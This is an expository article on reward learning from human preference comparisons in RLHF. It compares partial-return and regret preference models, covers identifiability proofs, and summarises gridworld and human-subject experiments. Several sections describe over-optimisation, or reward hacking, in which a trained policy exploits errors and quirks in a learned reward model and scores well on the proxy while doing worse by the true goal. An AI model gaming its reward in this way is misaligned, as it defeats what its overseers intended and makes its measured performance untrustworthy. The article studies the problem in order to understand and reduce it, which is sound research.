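# Over-optimisation of learned reward models, and whether a correct preference model yields an aligned reward

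## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where errors enter

Reward learning from preferences trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has written as a formula. A person compares two samples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores any piece of behaviour, and a training algorithm then changes the system so that its behaviour scores higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its best-known use is on large language models such as ChatGPT.

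The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Training a system hard to get high scores can make it worse by the standard those scores are meant to measure, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives "reward hacking" and "Goodhart's law" as other names for it.

One suspected cause of over-optimisation is the preference model, which is the method's assumption about how people turn rewards into answers. Without such an assumption, the answer "the left one is better" carries no information about a reward. The preference model takes a reward and two pieces of behaviour and gives the probability that a chooser with that reward prefers the first. Whether a correct preference model would eliminate over-optimisation or only remove one cause of it depends on what else can go wrong between the answers and the trained system.

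### A gridworld with a known reward

A robot moves on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one corner. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, including a move into the outer wall, which leaves the robot where it was.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. In this example, the robot's cell is the state, its move is the action, and the reward is −1 per move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards until the episode ends, so a robot that needs seven moves has a return of −7. Many tasks use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but this one does not. An optimal policy has the highest expected return available from every state, which here means taking any shortest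 route to the goal.

The value of a state is the expected return from that state under an optimal policy, so a cell four moves from the goal has a value of −4. The optimal advantage of an action is the change in expected return if the robot takes that action first and then behaves optimally, compared with behaving optimally from the start. A step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. A step away has an optimal advantage of −2, because the robot uses one move to step away and another to return. Bumping into the wall wastes one move, so its optimal advantage is −1. An optimal advantage is never positive, because no action can improve on the expected return of optimal behaviour.

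### Two rules for how people choose

People usually compare segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, rather than whole episodes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. About an hour of such comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand.

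Nearly all preference models in this literature have one form:

P(first preferred) = logistic(f(first) − f(second)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here f measures how good a segment is to the chooser. If two segments have equal f, the chooser picks each with probability 0.5. If one segment's f is higher by 1, the chooser picks it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 4, with probability 0.98. The chooser therefore makes mistakes, mostly when the two segments are close in f. Economists and psychologists have long used this form, called the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Doubling every reward doubles every difference in f and makes the choices more consistent, so the scale of a fitted reward also reflects how reliably the chooser picks the better segment.

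The disagreement is about f. The dominant choice is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed negated regret instead. The regret of a segment is the sum of the optimal advantages of its actions with the sign reversed, so it measures how far the segment's decisions fall short of optimal ones. Where chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

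regret = value of start state − (partial return + value of end state).

Now suppose two robots each start four moves from the goal, and one takes two steps away from it while the other takes two steps towards it.

| | Two steps away | Two steps towards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of start state | −4 | −4 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of end state | −6 | −2 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Both segments have a partial return of −2, so someone who chooses by partial return is indifferent and picks the good one with probability 0.5. Under the regret rule, the good segment's regret is lower by 4, so it is picked with probability logistic(4), about 0.98. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) use a pair with the same totals in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* and suspect that their readers will agree with the regret rule.

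The 2022 paper has a more drastic example. One car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, because the scrape incurs a penalty and the approach to the wall has not yet incurred one. Partial return and regret can also differ because of luck. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision whatever the outcome, and its regret is positive.

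The two rules coincide in the special case where both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. The start values then cancel, the end values are zero, and only the partial returns remain. The rules differ over fragments, where much of what matters lies outside the clip. Which rule better describes real people and which leads to better rewards are both empirical questions.

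### Fitting a reward to the answers

The fitting program never sees the reward. It has pairs of segments and a label for each pair, and it searches for the reward function under which those labels would have been most probable. The standard way to do this is to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ m₁ log P(first preferred) + m₂ log P(second preferred) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. The label sets m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0 if the chooser took the first segment, the reverse for the second, and one half each for a tie. Each label therefore costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward gave it. With natural logarithms a coin flip costs 0.69, a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one is expensive.

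The preference model determines P, and the gridworld pair shows how this can change the reward that is learned. Suppose the chooser prefers the two steps towards the goal. Under the regret rule, the true reward of −1 per move gives that preference a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. Under partial return, the same reward gives a loss of 0.69. A program that assumes partial return will therefore move away from the true reward to one that fits the label better, such as 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. The sums are then 0 and −4, and the probability is 0.98 again. But these numbers are the optimal advantages of the moves, not their rewards, so the program fits the label closely while learning a different function. Knox and colleagues examine how much this harms the policy in their 2023 paper.

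Practitioners also adjust the rule for careless mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make some mistakes even when two clips differ greatly. In the worked pair, this lowers the predicted probability of choosing the good answer from 0.98 to 0.93. It also reduces the loss for one contrary choice from about 4.0 to 2.7, so a single mistake affects the fitted reward less.

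### One prompt, two responses

Most of the practical interest is in text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on how developers train language models after the initial stage of text prediction, Lambert (2025) explains how the terms apply to text. The prompt is the state, and the complete response is a single action that ends the episode. A person or another model sees one prompt with two responses and picks one.

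The preference model here is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength p and that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is written as e^r, this probability becomes logistic(rᵢ − rⱼ), the same form as before with the score r in place of f. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. Training lowers −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

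In this setting, the choice between partial return and regret makes almost no difference. The partial return of a one-step segment is the score of the response. Its regret is the score of the best possible response to that prompt minus its own score. Since both responses answer the same prompt, the best score cancels in the comparison. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe single-step training as effectively collapsing the differences between preference models. The differences return when an answer affects what the user asks next, or when a system acts over many steps. So a gridworld experiment in which one preference model outperforms the other applies to chatbots only to the extent that their training compares stretches of interaction rather than single answers. Errors that remain even when the preference model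 is correct can arise in either setting.

The term "preference model" has a second meaning in the literature on language models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for the trained network whose scores serve as the reward, and Lambert calls the same object a "reward / preference model". Knox and colleagues use the term for the rule that gives the choice probabilities. Here, "preference model" means the rule, and "reward model" means the trained network. The distinction matters because a correct rule does not make the network accurate.

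### Using the learned reward

Policy optimisation samples responses from the system, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for doing this with language models. Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the system.

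Either way, the resulting policy moves away from the original, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far. It is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original. For best-of-N, the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound and not always exact. For example, if the original policy always gives the same answer, best-of-N leaves it unchanged, so the divergence is zero for any N.

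During training, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty is a constant times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A larger constant keeps the policy closer to that point, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable.

### Three sources of error

The true reward defines what the chooser wants, and the learned reward is a proxy for it. Three faults can cause a policy to score well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

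The assumed rule for how people choose may be wrong. People may judge clips by where they lead, while the reward is fitted as if they added up rewards, as in the gridworld pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that in tasks with many steps, a preference model that describes people poorly is liable to yield a poor approximation of their reward. More data does not correct this error and only makes the estimate of the wrong function more precise.

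The reward may be badly fitted even when the preference model is correct, because labels are finite and noisy, and a network may be too small or too poorly trained to represent the true reward. Sometimes the labels also lack the information needed to identify the true reward. Under partial return, adding the same constant to every step does not affect comparisons between equally long segments, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish a reward of −1 per move from +1 per move. Knox and colleagues point out that in a task like the gridworld, this shift reverses the goal, because a robot that earns +1 for every move gets the most reward by never arriving.

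A reward model's average error depends on which responses it is measured on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the error at a given prompt and response as the learned reward minus the target reward. It distinguishes between the average error on the reward model's training data and the average error on responses that the current policy produces. A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and large errors on kinds of responses that nobody compared. Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, is a poor measure of its error on such responses.

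That leaves the optimiser, which may exploit whatever error remains. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names this as a limitation of PPO-based training, which depends critically on the quality of the reward model. No intent is necessary, only selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a minimal example in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true gain from picking a response with a high proxy score is the proxy gain multiplied by

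variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If true quality and noise have equal variances, a response that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 above average in true quality, and the other half of the apparent gain is noise. Searching for high scores selects responses whose noise happened to be large and positive, even though the noise did not favour them beforehand.

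In this example, the true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues instead measured a true reward that rose and then fell. They conclude that either the noise in their experiments violates the example's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work. One possible explanation is that errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

Bai and colleagues detected exploitation of a reward model without access to a true reward. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. Both came from the same fitting procedure and the same kind of data, so a difference in the assumed rule cannot explain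 the gap; the policy had found quirks of the particular network it trained against. However, the test cannot detect an error that both reward models share, such as one caused by a wrong rule.

One remedy is to keep asking people to compare examples of the policy's current behaviour while it trains. Christiano and colleagues did this and found that it stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The new comparisons provide evidence about behaviour that the old data didn't cover.

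In practice, the three faults are hard to tell apart. A wrong rule leads to a wrong reward model, which the optimiser can then exploit, and it is hard to tell from the resulting policy which fault came first. When people make the choices, nobody knows the true rule, so nobody can be sure that the assumed rule is correct. In a simulation, this fault is easy to remove. The experimenter picks a reward, uses a preference model to generate labels from it, and fits a new reward with the same preference model. The rule is then correct by construction, so any remaining failure must come from the fit or the optimiser. The remaining question is whether the learned reward is then aligned, meaning that a policy optimised for it also does well by the true reward.

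## Preference models trained on labels they generated themselves

Knox and colleagues ran this kind of simulation in their 2022 paper, once with partial return as the rule and once with regret. If a correct preference model were enough to yield an aligned reward, both learned rewards should have led to good policies.

Regret did better, both in proofs about unlimited labels and in experiments with up to 3,000 of them.

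### What unlimited labels determine

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its parameters can be recovered from enough of the data it generates. Here the parameters are the hidden reward function and the discount factor. Knox and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every possible pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often, each time with a fresh label from the preference model. Many combinations of reward and discount factor may minimise the cross-entropy loss on this dataset. The preference model is identifiable if, for any environment, true reward and segment length, every one of these combinations has the same set of optimal policies as the true combination.

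A learned reward can meet the definition without being identical to the true reward. In the seven-by-seven gridworld, a reward of −2 per move has the same optimal policies as −1 per move, as does a reward equal to the optimal advantage of each move, so any of these would count as a success. This standard is reasonable if training finds an optimal policy, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that practical algorithms often do not. Two rewards with the same best policy can rank the other policies differently, so a training run that stops short of the best policy may end with a worse policy under the learned reward than it would have under the true one.

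Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Their proof assumes only that the chooser picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal.

1. A reward that minimises the loss must reproduce the choice probability for every pair. The true reward does so, and no other set of probabilities has a loss as low.
2. These probabilities put all segments in order of regret. The learned reward therefore orders the segments in the same way as the true reward.
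3. Regret is never below 0, and it equals 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the order are therefore exactly the optimal ones, under both rewards.
4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it appears there in one of these top segments. The optimal actions in each state fix the set of optimal policies, so both rewards have the same set.

The argument depends only on the order of the segments, not on the size of any probability. It therefore applies both to a chooser who makes no mistakes and to one whose mistakes don't follow the logistic pattern.

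### What partial return leaves open

For partial return, however, Knox and colleagues describe several situations in which even an infinite set of correctly interpreted labels fits rewards with different optimal policies.

One of them involves a gamble. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky action that gives either a prize or a penalty of −10 with equal probability. The episode then ends. With a prize of 11 the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. With a prize of 9 it is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. Suppose the chooser makes no mistakes:

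| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the gamble | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Ranking by partial return | win, safe, lose | win, safe, lose |
| Ranking by regret | win and lose tie, then safe | safe, then win and lose tie |

Under partial return, the two rewards produce identical labels, because the labels only rank the outcomes. The value of a gamble also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Under regret, the chooser judges the action rather than how it turned out, so the labels change when the best action changes. This result requires the general definition of regret as a sum of optimal advantages. The simplified formula for tasks without chance has the same weakness here as partial return.

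Labels reveal more about the reward when the chooser sometimes makes mistakes. Under the logistic rule, someone comparing the safe outcome with the win picks the safe one about once in 60,000 times if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 times if it is 9. With unlimited labels, that difference is enough to tell the two prizes apart. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the chooser follows the logistic rule with partial return, and the comparisons cover fragments of every length, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The logarithm of the odds of a choice equals the difference in partial return, so comparing a single move with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, gives the reward of that move.

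This fix depends on the mistakes following one exact mathematical form. Skalse and colleagues themselves stress this dependence, and Knox and colleagues call it "an undesirable crutch". The fix also needs many labels. In the gamble, telling a prize of 11 from a prize of 9 would take tens of thousands of answers about a single pair.

Noiseless partial return can also fail in deterministic environments. Suppose an agent can leave a room through a nearby exit, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the nearby exit is better. Someone comparing single steps prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases, because a single step leaves out the rest of the detour. Longer segments do not solve the problem in general, since Knox and colleagues show how to build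 a detour longer than any given segment length.

When labels are generated from partial return and the compared segments are equally long, adding a constant to every reward does not affect the label probabilities, with or without noise. In the gridworld, for example, rewards of −1 and +1 per move produce the same probabilities. The shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return then changes by the same amount. Labels generated from regret do reflect a shift that changes which actions are optimal, because it also changes which segments have zero regret. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues, who allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Adding a constant c to every reward adds 3c to the return of a three-step fragment and 2c to that of a two-step fragment, so the labels can reveal the constant.

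When segments are only one step long, the discount factor also can't be inferred from labels based on partial return, even though it can change which action is best. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or nothing now and a reward of 2 on the next step. Waiting is worth 1.8 with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.8 with a factor of 0.4. The partial return of a one-step segment is its immediate reward under either factor, so the labels are the same. Regret does depend on the factor, because it includes the discounted value of what comes next.

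Knox and colleagues note that the best-known language models learned from one-step segments. If the response ends the episode, there is no later reward to discount, so this failure matters only to developers who want a model to plan over several turns. Those developers can avoid it by supplying the discount factor along with the labels.

### Approximating regret with successor features

Regret is harder to learn from in practice because it takes much more computation than partial return. A segment's partial return under a candidate reward is just the sum of a few numbers. Computing its regret requires the optimal values of the states, which would mean solving the whole task again each time the candidate changed, and the candidate changes thousands of times while a reward is being fitted.

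Knox and colleagues get round this with successor features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a move, such as whether it uses fuel, picks up a coin or reaches the goal. The weights w are unknown. A policy's successor features ψ are the expected totals of each feature from a given state onwards, and they do not depend on the weights. The value of the policy is then

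value under w = ψ · w.

Suppose a policy starting from some cell makes five moves, picks up one coin and reaches the goal, so ψ = (5, 1, 1). With weights of −1 per move, 1 per coin and 50 for the goal, its value is 46. If the candidate weight for a move changes to −2, the value becomes 41, which the program can compute with only one multiplication.

The algorithm first builds a library of policies by drawing random reward weights, solving the task for each draw and saving the successor features of the resulting policy. It stops when 300 draws in a row produce nothing new. During fitting, it uses the current weights to score every saved policy in every relevant state, and takes the best score as its estimate of the optimal value. It estimates action values in the same way. From these estimates it computes the regret of each segment, the probability of each label and the loss, and adjusts the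 weights to lower the loss. In place of the exact best score, it uses a smooth average weighted heavily towards the best policy, so that it can calculate which way to adjust the weights.

No saved policy can be better than the optimal one, so the estimates never exceed the true optimal values. Their accuracy depends on how varied the library is. Knox and colleagues also removed every policy that was optimal for the hidden reward, since a developer would not normally have such a policy in advance. This should have put the regret learner at a disadvantage, because it worked with an approximation of the rule that had generated its labels, while the partial return learner used its rule exactly.

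The method also runs more slowly than learning from partial return. Its loss tended to fall and then spike during training, so Knox and colleagues kept the weights from the point where the loss was lowest. They saw no sign of overfitting with only six features, but they warn that a more complex reward might need a separate test set.

### One hundred gridworlds

For the main experiment, Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery maps, each with 15 to 150 cells and one destination. Ordinary moves gave a reward of −1, and some cells had an extra penalty or a coin. In many maps, other cells ended the episode in failure. Moves were deterministic. To make each segment, the researchers picked a starting cell and three actions at random.

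The partial return and regret rules labelled the same pairs of segments, in datasets ranging from 3 pairs to 3,000. In the noisy version, each label was drawn at random using the logistic probability. In the noiseless version, the label always favoured the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on the rule. The learning algorithm used a model of noisy choices in both versions, but it could still fit noiseless labels because scaling up all the rewards pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

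They then used value iteration, which solves small tasks almost exactly, to find the optimal policy for each learned reward, and measured that policy's average return under the hidden reward. They normalised scores so that random movement gets 0 and optimal behaviour gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The true reward was always among the candidates, since it was a weighted sum of the same features. This setup removes most of the difficulties of real training, so a low score had to come from the labels or the fitting.

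The paper's appendix gives the number of maps on which each rule led to a near-optimal policy, without stating whether these labels were noisy:

| Labelled pairs | Regret | Partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 39 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 22 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 2 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 1 |

The regret model did better than the partial return model at every dataset size, and did slightly better with 30 labels than partial return did with 100. More data narrowed the gap from about ten maps to five. With 3,000 labels, partial return still failed on nine maps and regret on four. At every size, only partial return succeeded on some maps, 12 with 10 labels and 3 with 3,000.

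Knox and colleagues tested the difference in normalised return with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two rules map by map. They set all scores below −1 to −1, because it hardly matters how much worse than random a policy is. There were 14 comparisons, one for each combination of seven dataset sizes and two kinds of labels. The p-value was below 0.01 in 8 of them and below 0.05 in 12, all except the two that used datasets of only three pairs. All the comparisons involve the same family of small maps, so the evidence is good for these maps but weaker for other kinds of task.

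They also used one rule to generate the labels and the other to learn from them. Each rule did best on labels it had generated itself. Knox and colleagues return to one of these mismatches in their 2023 paper.

### Early endings, longer segments and chance

Episodes on the delivery maps vary in length, so adding a constant c to every reward could change the best policy without changing the labels. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues included segments in which the episode ends before the third action, and fixed the reward after the end at 0. The shift then adds c to the return of a segment with one real move and 3c to that of a segment with three, so it can change the labels. Without these segments, partial return did worse and regret did about as well as before. Poor tuning does not explain this result, since they chose the learning rate separately for each variant.

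The fix assumes that the chooser places no value on anything after the episode ends, which the labels do not support. Someone who thinks a delivery van can start another job after finishing one may not assume this. Other developers normalise the learned rewards, penalise large ones or force every episode to the same length. Each of these methods selects one reward from many that fit equally well, usually without an argument that it is the right one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later addressed the same problem by adding 50 synthetically labelled pairs to each of their datasets.

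Segment length also affected partial return more than regret. Knox and colleagues varied the length from 1 step to 20 on 30 maps. With noiseless labels, partial return did clearly better as segments got longer, with an average rank correlation between length and success of 0.80, where 1 would mean that every increase in length brought an improvement. For regret, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. With noisy labels, both rules improved with length, but the gain for regret was too small to see in the graphs. At 20 steps and without noise, the two rules did about equally well. A longer segment contains more of the consequences that partial return otherwise leaves out, which fits the earlier observation that the two rules coincide for complete episodes from the same start.

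The regret model had its largest advantage in tasks with random outcomes. Knox and colleagues built five-by-five maps with a safe exit worth 50 and one or more risky exits, which gave a prize or a penalty with equal probability. They used ten maps per condition and 3,000 labelled pairs per map. The table shows the share of maps on which the learned policy was near-optimal.

| Prize and penalty | Average of the gamble | Regret, either kind of label | Partial return, noiseless | Partial return, noisy |
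|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | −24.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 and −50 | 475 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 and −1 | 49.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 and −1,000 | −450 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The results match the theory closely. In the first row, both outcomes of the gamble are worse than the safe exit, so a ranking of outcomes is enough to identify the best choice. In the third row, the gamble and the safe exit are worth almost the same, so either choice is near-optimal. In the other two rows, the best choice depends on the sizes of the prize and the penalty, and noiseless partial return failed on every map.

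In theory, noisy labels should have revealed those sizes, but they did not when the prize was 1,000. A logistic chooser almost never picks the worse of two outcomes that differ by 950, so the labels had almost no noise. Noisy labels did help in the last row, where the differences are also large, and the paper does not explain why.

### A correct rule with uninformative labels

Suppose someone answers every question by tossing a coin. The correct preference model gives each segment a probability of 0.5. A program using this model makes no error about how the person chooses, but it learns nothing about what the person wants, because every reward fits the answers equally well.

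A preference model is correct if it describes how the chooser produced the labels, and informative if labels produced that way narrow down the reward enough to get the right policy. Whether it is informative depends on how people choose, so a better learner cannot recover information that their choices leave out. The partial return model, for example, can be correct and still fail to distinguish a reward that favours a gamble from one that does not.

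The finite experiment alone would not establish this, because partial return might need more labels or its fitting procedure might be at fault. The proofs rule out both explanations for the cases they cover, because they assume infinite data and a perfect fit. The maps with risky exits then show the predicted failure with an actual algorithm. The evidence from the deterministic maps is less clear. Partial return was still improving slightly at 3,000 labels, and the paper does not identify what caused the nine remaining failures. Partial return succeeded on 91 of the 100 maps, so the labels it generates are often informative enough.

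The regret model itself failed four times, which shows that an identifiable preference model does not guarantee an aligned reward when data is finite. The identifiability proof does not account for the approximation of regret or for an unlucky sample of segments.

Which rule is more informative also depends on where the reward will be used. The gamble with a prize of 11 and a penalty of −10 has an average of 0.5, and so does one with a prize of 1 and a penalty of 0. Regret depends only on that average, so the two rewards produce identical regret labels, with or without noise. If the chance of winning then falls from 50% to 10%, the true value of the gamble drops to −7.9, but under the other reward it is still positive, at 0.1, and a policy optimised for that reward would go on gambling. Labels from a logistic chooser who judges by partial return would have distinguished the two rewards, because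 such a chooser nearly always prefers the safe outcome to a penalty of −10 but is indifferent between the safe outcome and a penalty of 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove this point more broadly. If labels depend on the reward only through the values of actions, and rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, then the labels do not constrain what the learned reward implies wherever the environment's dynamics have changed. The theorem applies to regret because regret is calculated from the values of actions. The identifiability of regret is therefore guaranteed only for the environment in which people compared the segments.

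### Choosers who do not know the best action

A serious objection to the comparison is that the regret labels were harder to produce. The simulated chooser only had to add up three rewards to label by partial return, but to label by regret it needed the optimal value of every state it was shown. Knox and colleagues therefore had to solve each map before they could label anything by regret, and the labels contained part of the solution. The proof of identifiability relies on this, since the top-ranked segments are examples of optimal behaviour, which a program could copy without working out a reward.

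*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) fits a policy directly to preferences by supervised learning, without successor features or a separate reward model. It does this using maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which values randomness as well as reward. In this framework, the logarithm of the policy's probability for an action can replace the advantage.

Two later papers develop this line of work. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that regret-based methods wrongly treat every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, and so can attribute the effects of a poor policy to bad luck. Its method accounts for the policy that actually produced each segment. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to language models, where this confusion between poor policy and bad luck does not arise and the method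 can use preferences about intermediate reasoning steps.

The objection doesn't affect the negative result, because partial return failed on labels from a correct partial return chooser, and that failure doesn't depend on the regret model. It does weaken the case for assuming regret when the labels come from people. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which will be less true where people have less expertise. In the same paper, they compare both rules with human choices on a task designed to make optimal behaviour hard to find.

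*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which the chooser is mistaken about the environment. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and therefore prefers a step to the left. A program that assumes the person chooses by regret, has the correct map of the grid, and assumes the person does too can explain this preference only by placing a large reward on the left, which treats the person's false belief as a goal.

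They propose a rule based on the bootstrapped return of a segment:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the chooser's estimate of the value of the end state.

The program fits the estimate, which may be wrong, together with the reward. In the example, it represents the false belief as a high estimated value at the left edge and still assigns the reward to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. People may often prefer sequences in which their opponent loses a queen, but the learned reward should still be for winning, since capturing the queen is only a means to that end.

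They prove that this separation works if the person's preferences between complete futures follow some reward and the person judges each segment by the future they imagine coming after it. The imagined future need not be realistic. In a test on a five-by-five grid, they simulated two people with the same goal, one of whom believed that a robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the same reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the true reward ranged from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the estimated future values were larger, and faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancel.

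Bootstrapped return works in more cases than regret, but not in all of them. It includes partial return as the special case where every estimated value is 0. If people choose by regret, learning with bootstrapped return still gives an aligned reward as long as they understand the environment correctly. If they have false beliefs about it, Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the three rules is guaranteed to recover an aligned reward. The benefit therefore depends on whether people choose by bootstrapped return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) builds on the same model of choice and defends it by appeal to common sense, but neither that appeal nor the proof shows that people choose this way.

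A labeller with perfect knowledge of the environment can still give unhelpful regret labels, because regret assumes optimal behaviour after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will drive imperfectly, a label favouring that road may lead it to drive off the cliff. The paper replaces the optimal advantage in the regret rule with the advantage under the policy that the labeller expects the agent to follow.

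The simulation used a seven-by-seven grid with two cliff cells and an agent that sometimes took random actions. When the agent did so 50% of the time, ordinary regret labels, which assume perfect behaviour, led to an average return of −8.45, against −7.36 for labels that assumed the true error rate. At 30% the difference was smaller, −4.07 against −3.70. At 10% the ordinary labels did better, with 3.11 against 1.47. In this grid, ordinary regret labels were harmful only when the agent was very unreliable, and the loss was modest.

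Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's choices depend on such expectations. They asked 259 people to compare clips of a self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third watched no video. After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, they analysed 138 people's answers, 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015), although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

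## Which preference model fits human choices, and which learns the better reward

A simulated chooser follows whatever rule the experimenter gives it. To see which rule better matches people's choices, Knox and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of a delivery van. They then used the answers to learn a reward under each rule.

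### The delivery task

The van moves on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A roadblock subtracts 1 more, while a coin adds 1 and never runs out, so at best it cancels the penalty for the move. Reaching the destination gives +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. From every cell, the best plan finishes at the destination.

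To grade a learned reward, the researchers had to know the true one, so they taught it to their subjects. They expressed rewards as dollar amounts and described the goal as maximising the van's financial outcome. Subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two features, then for two episodes on the real map. Each subject then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

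The task was designed so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route, which made the test harder for the regret model.

Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the task, and another 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The results therefore come from the third of participants who best understood the reward, 50 people who gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. Filtering people by their answers could bias a comparison of preference models, but a collision scores badly under both models, so this filter does not obviously favour either.

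### How well each rule predicts the answers

Since the subjects had learned the true reward, the researchers could use each rule to compute the probability of every answer from that reward. They fitted only a scale for the rewards, using ten-fold cross-validation, in which they fitted it on nine tenths of the data and measured the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth.

| Rule | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
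|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Weighted mix | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the rule assigned to the answers people chose. Regret predicts these answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well.

Two features of the data keep these probabilities low. A "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the rule predicts, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules favour different segments. Such pairs help tell the rules apart, but the gap might be smaller on pairs picked at random.

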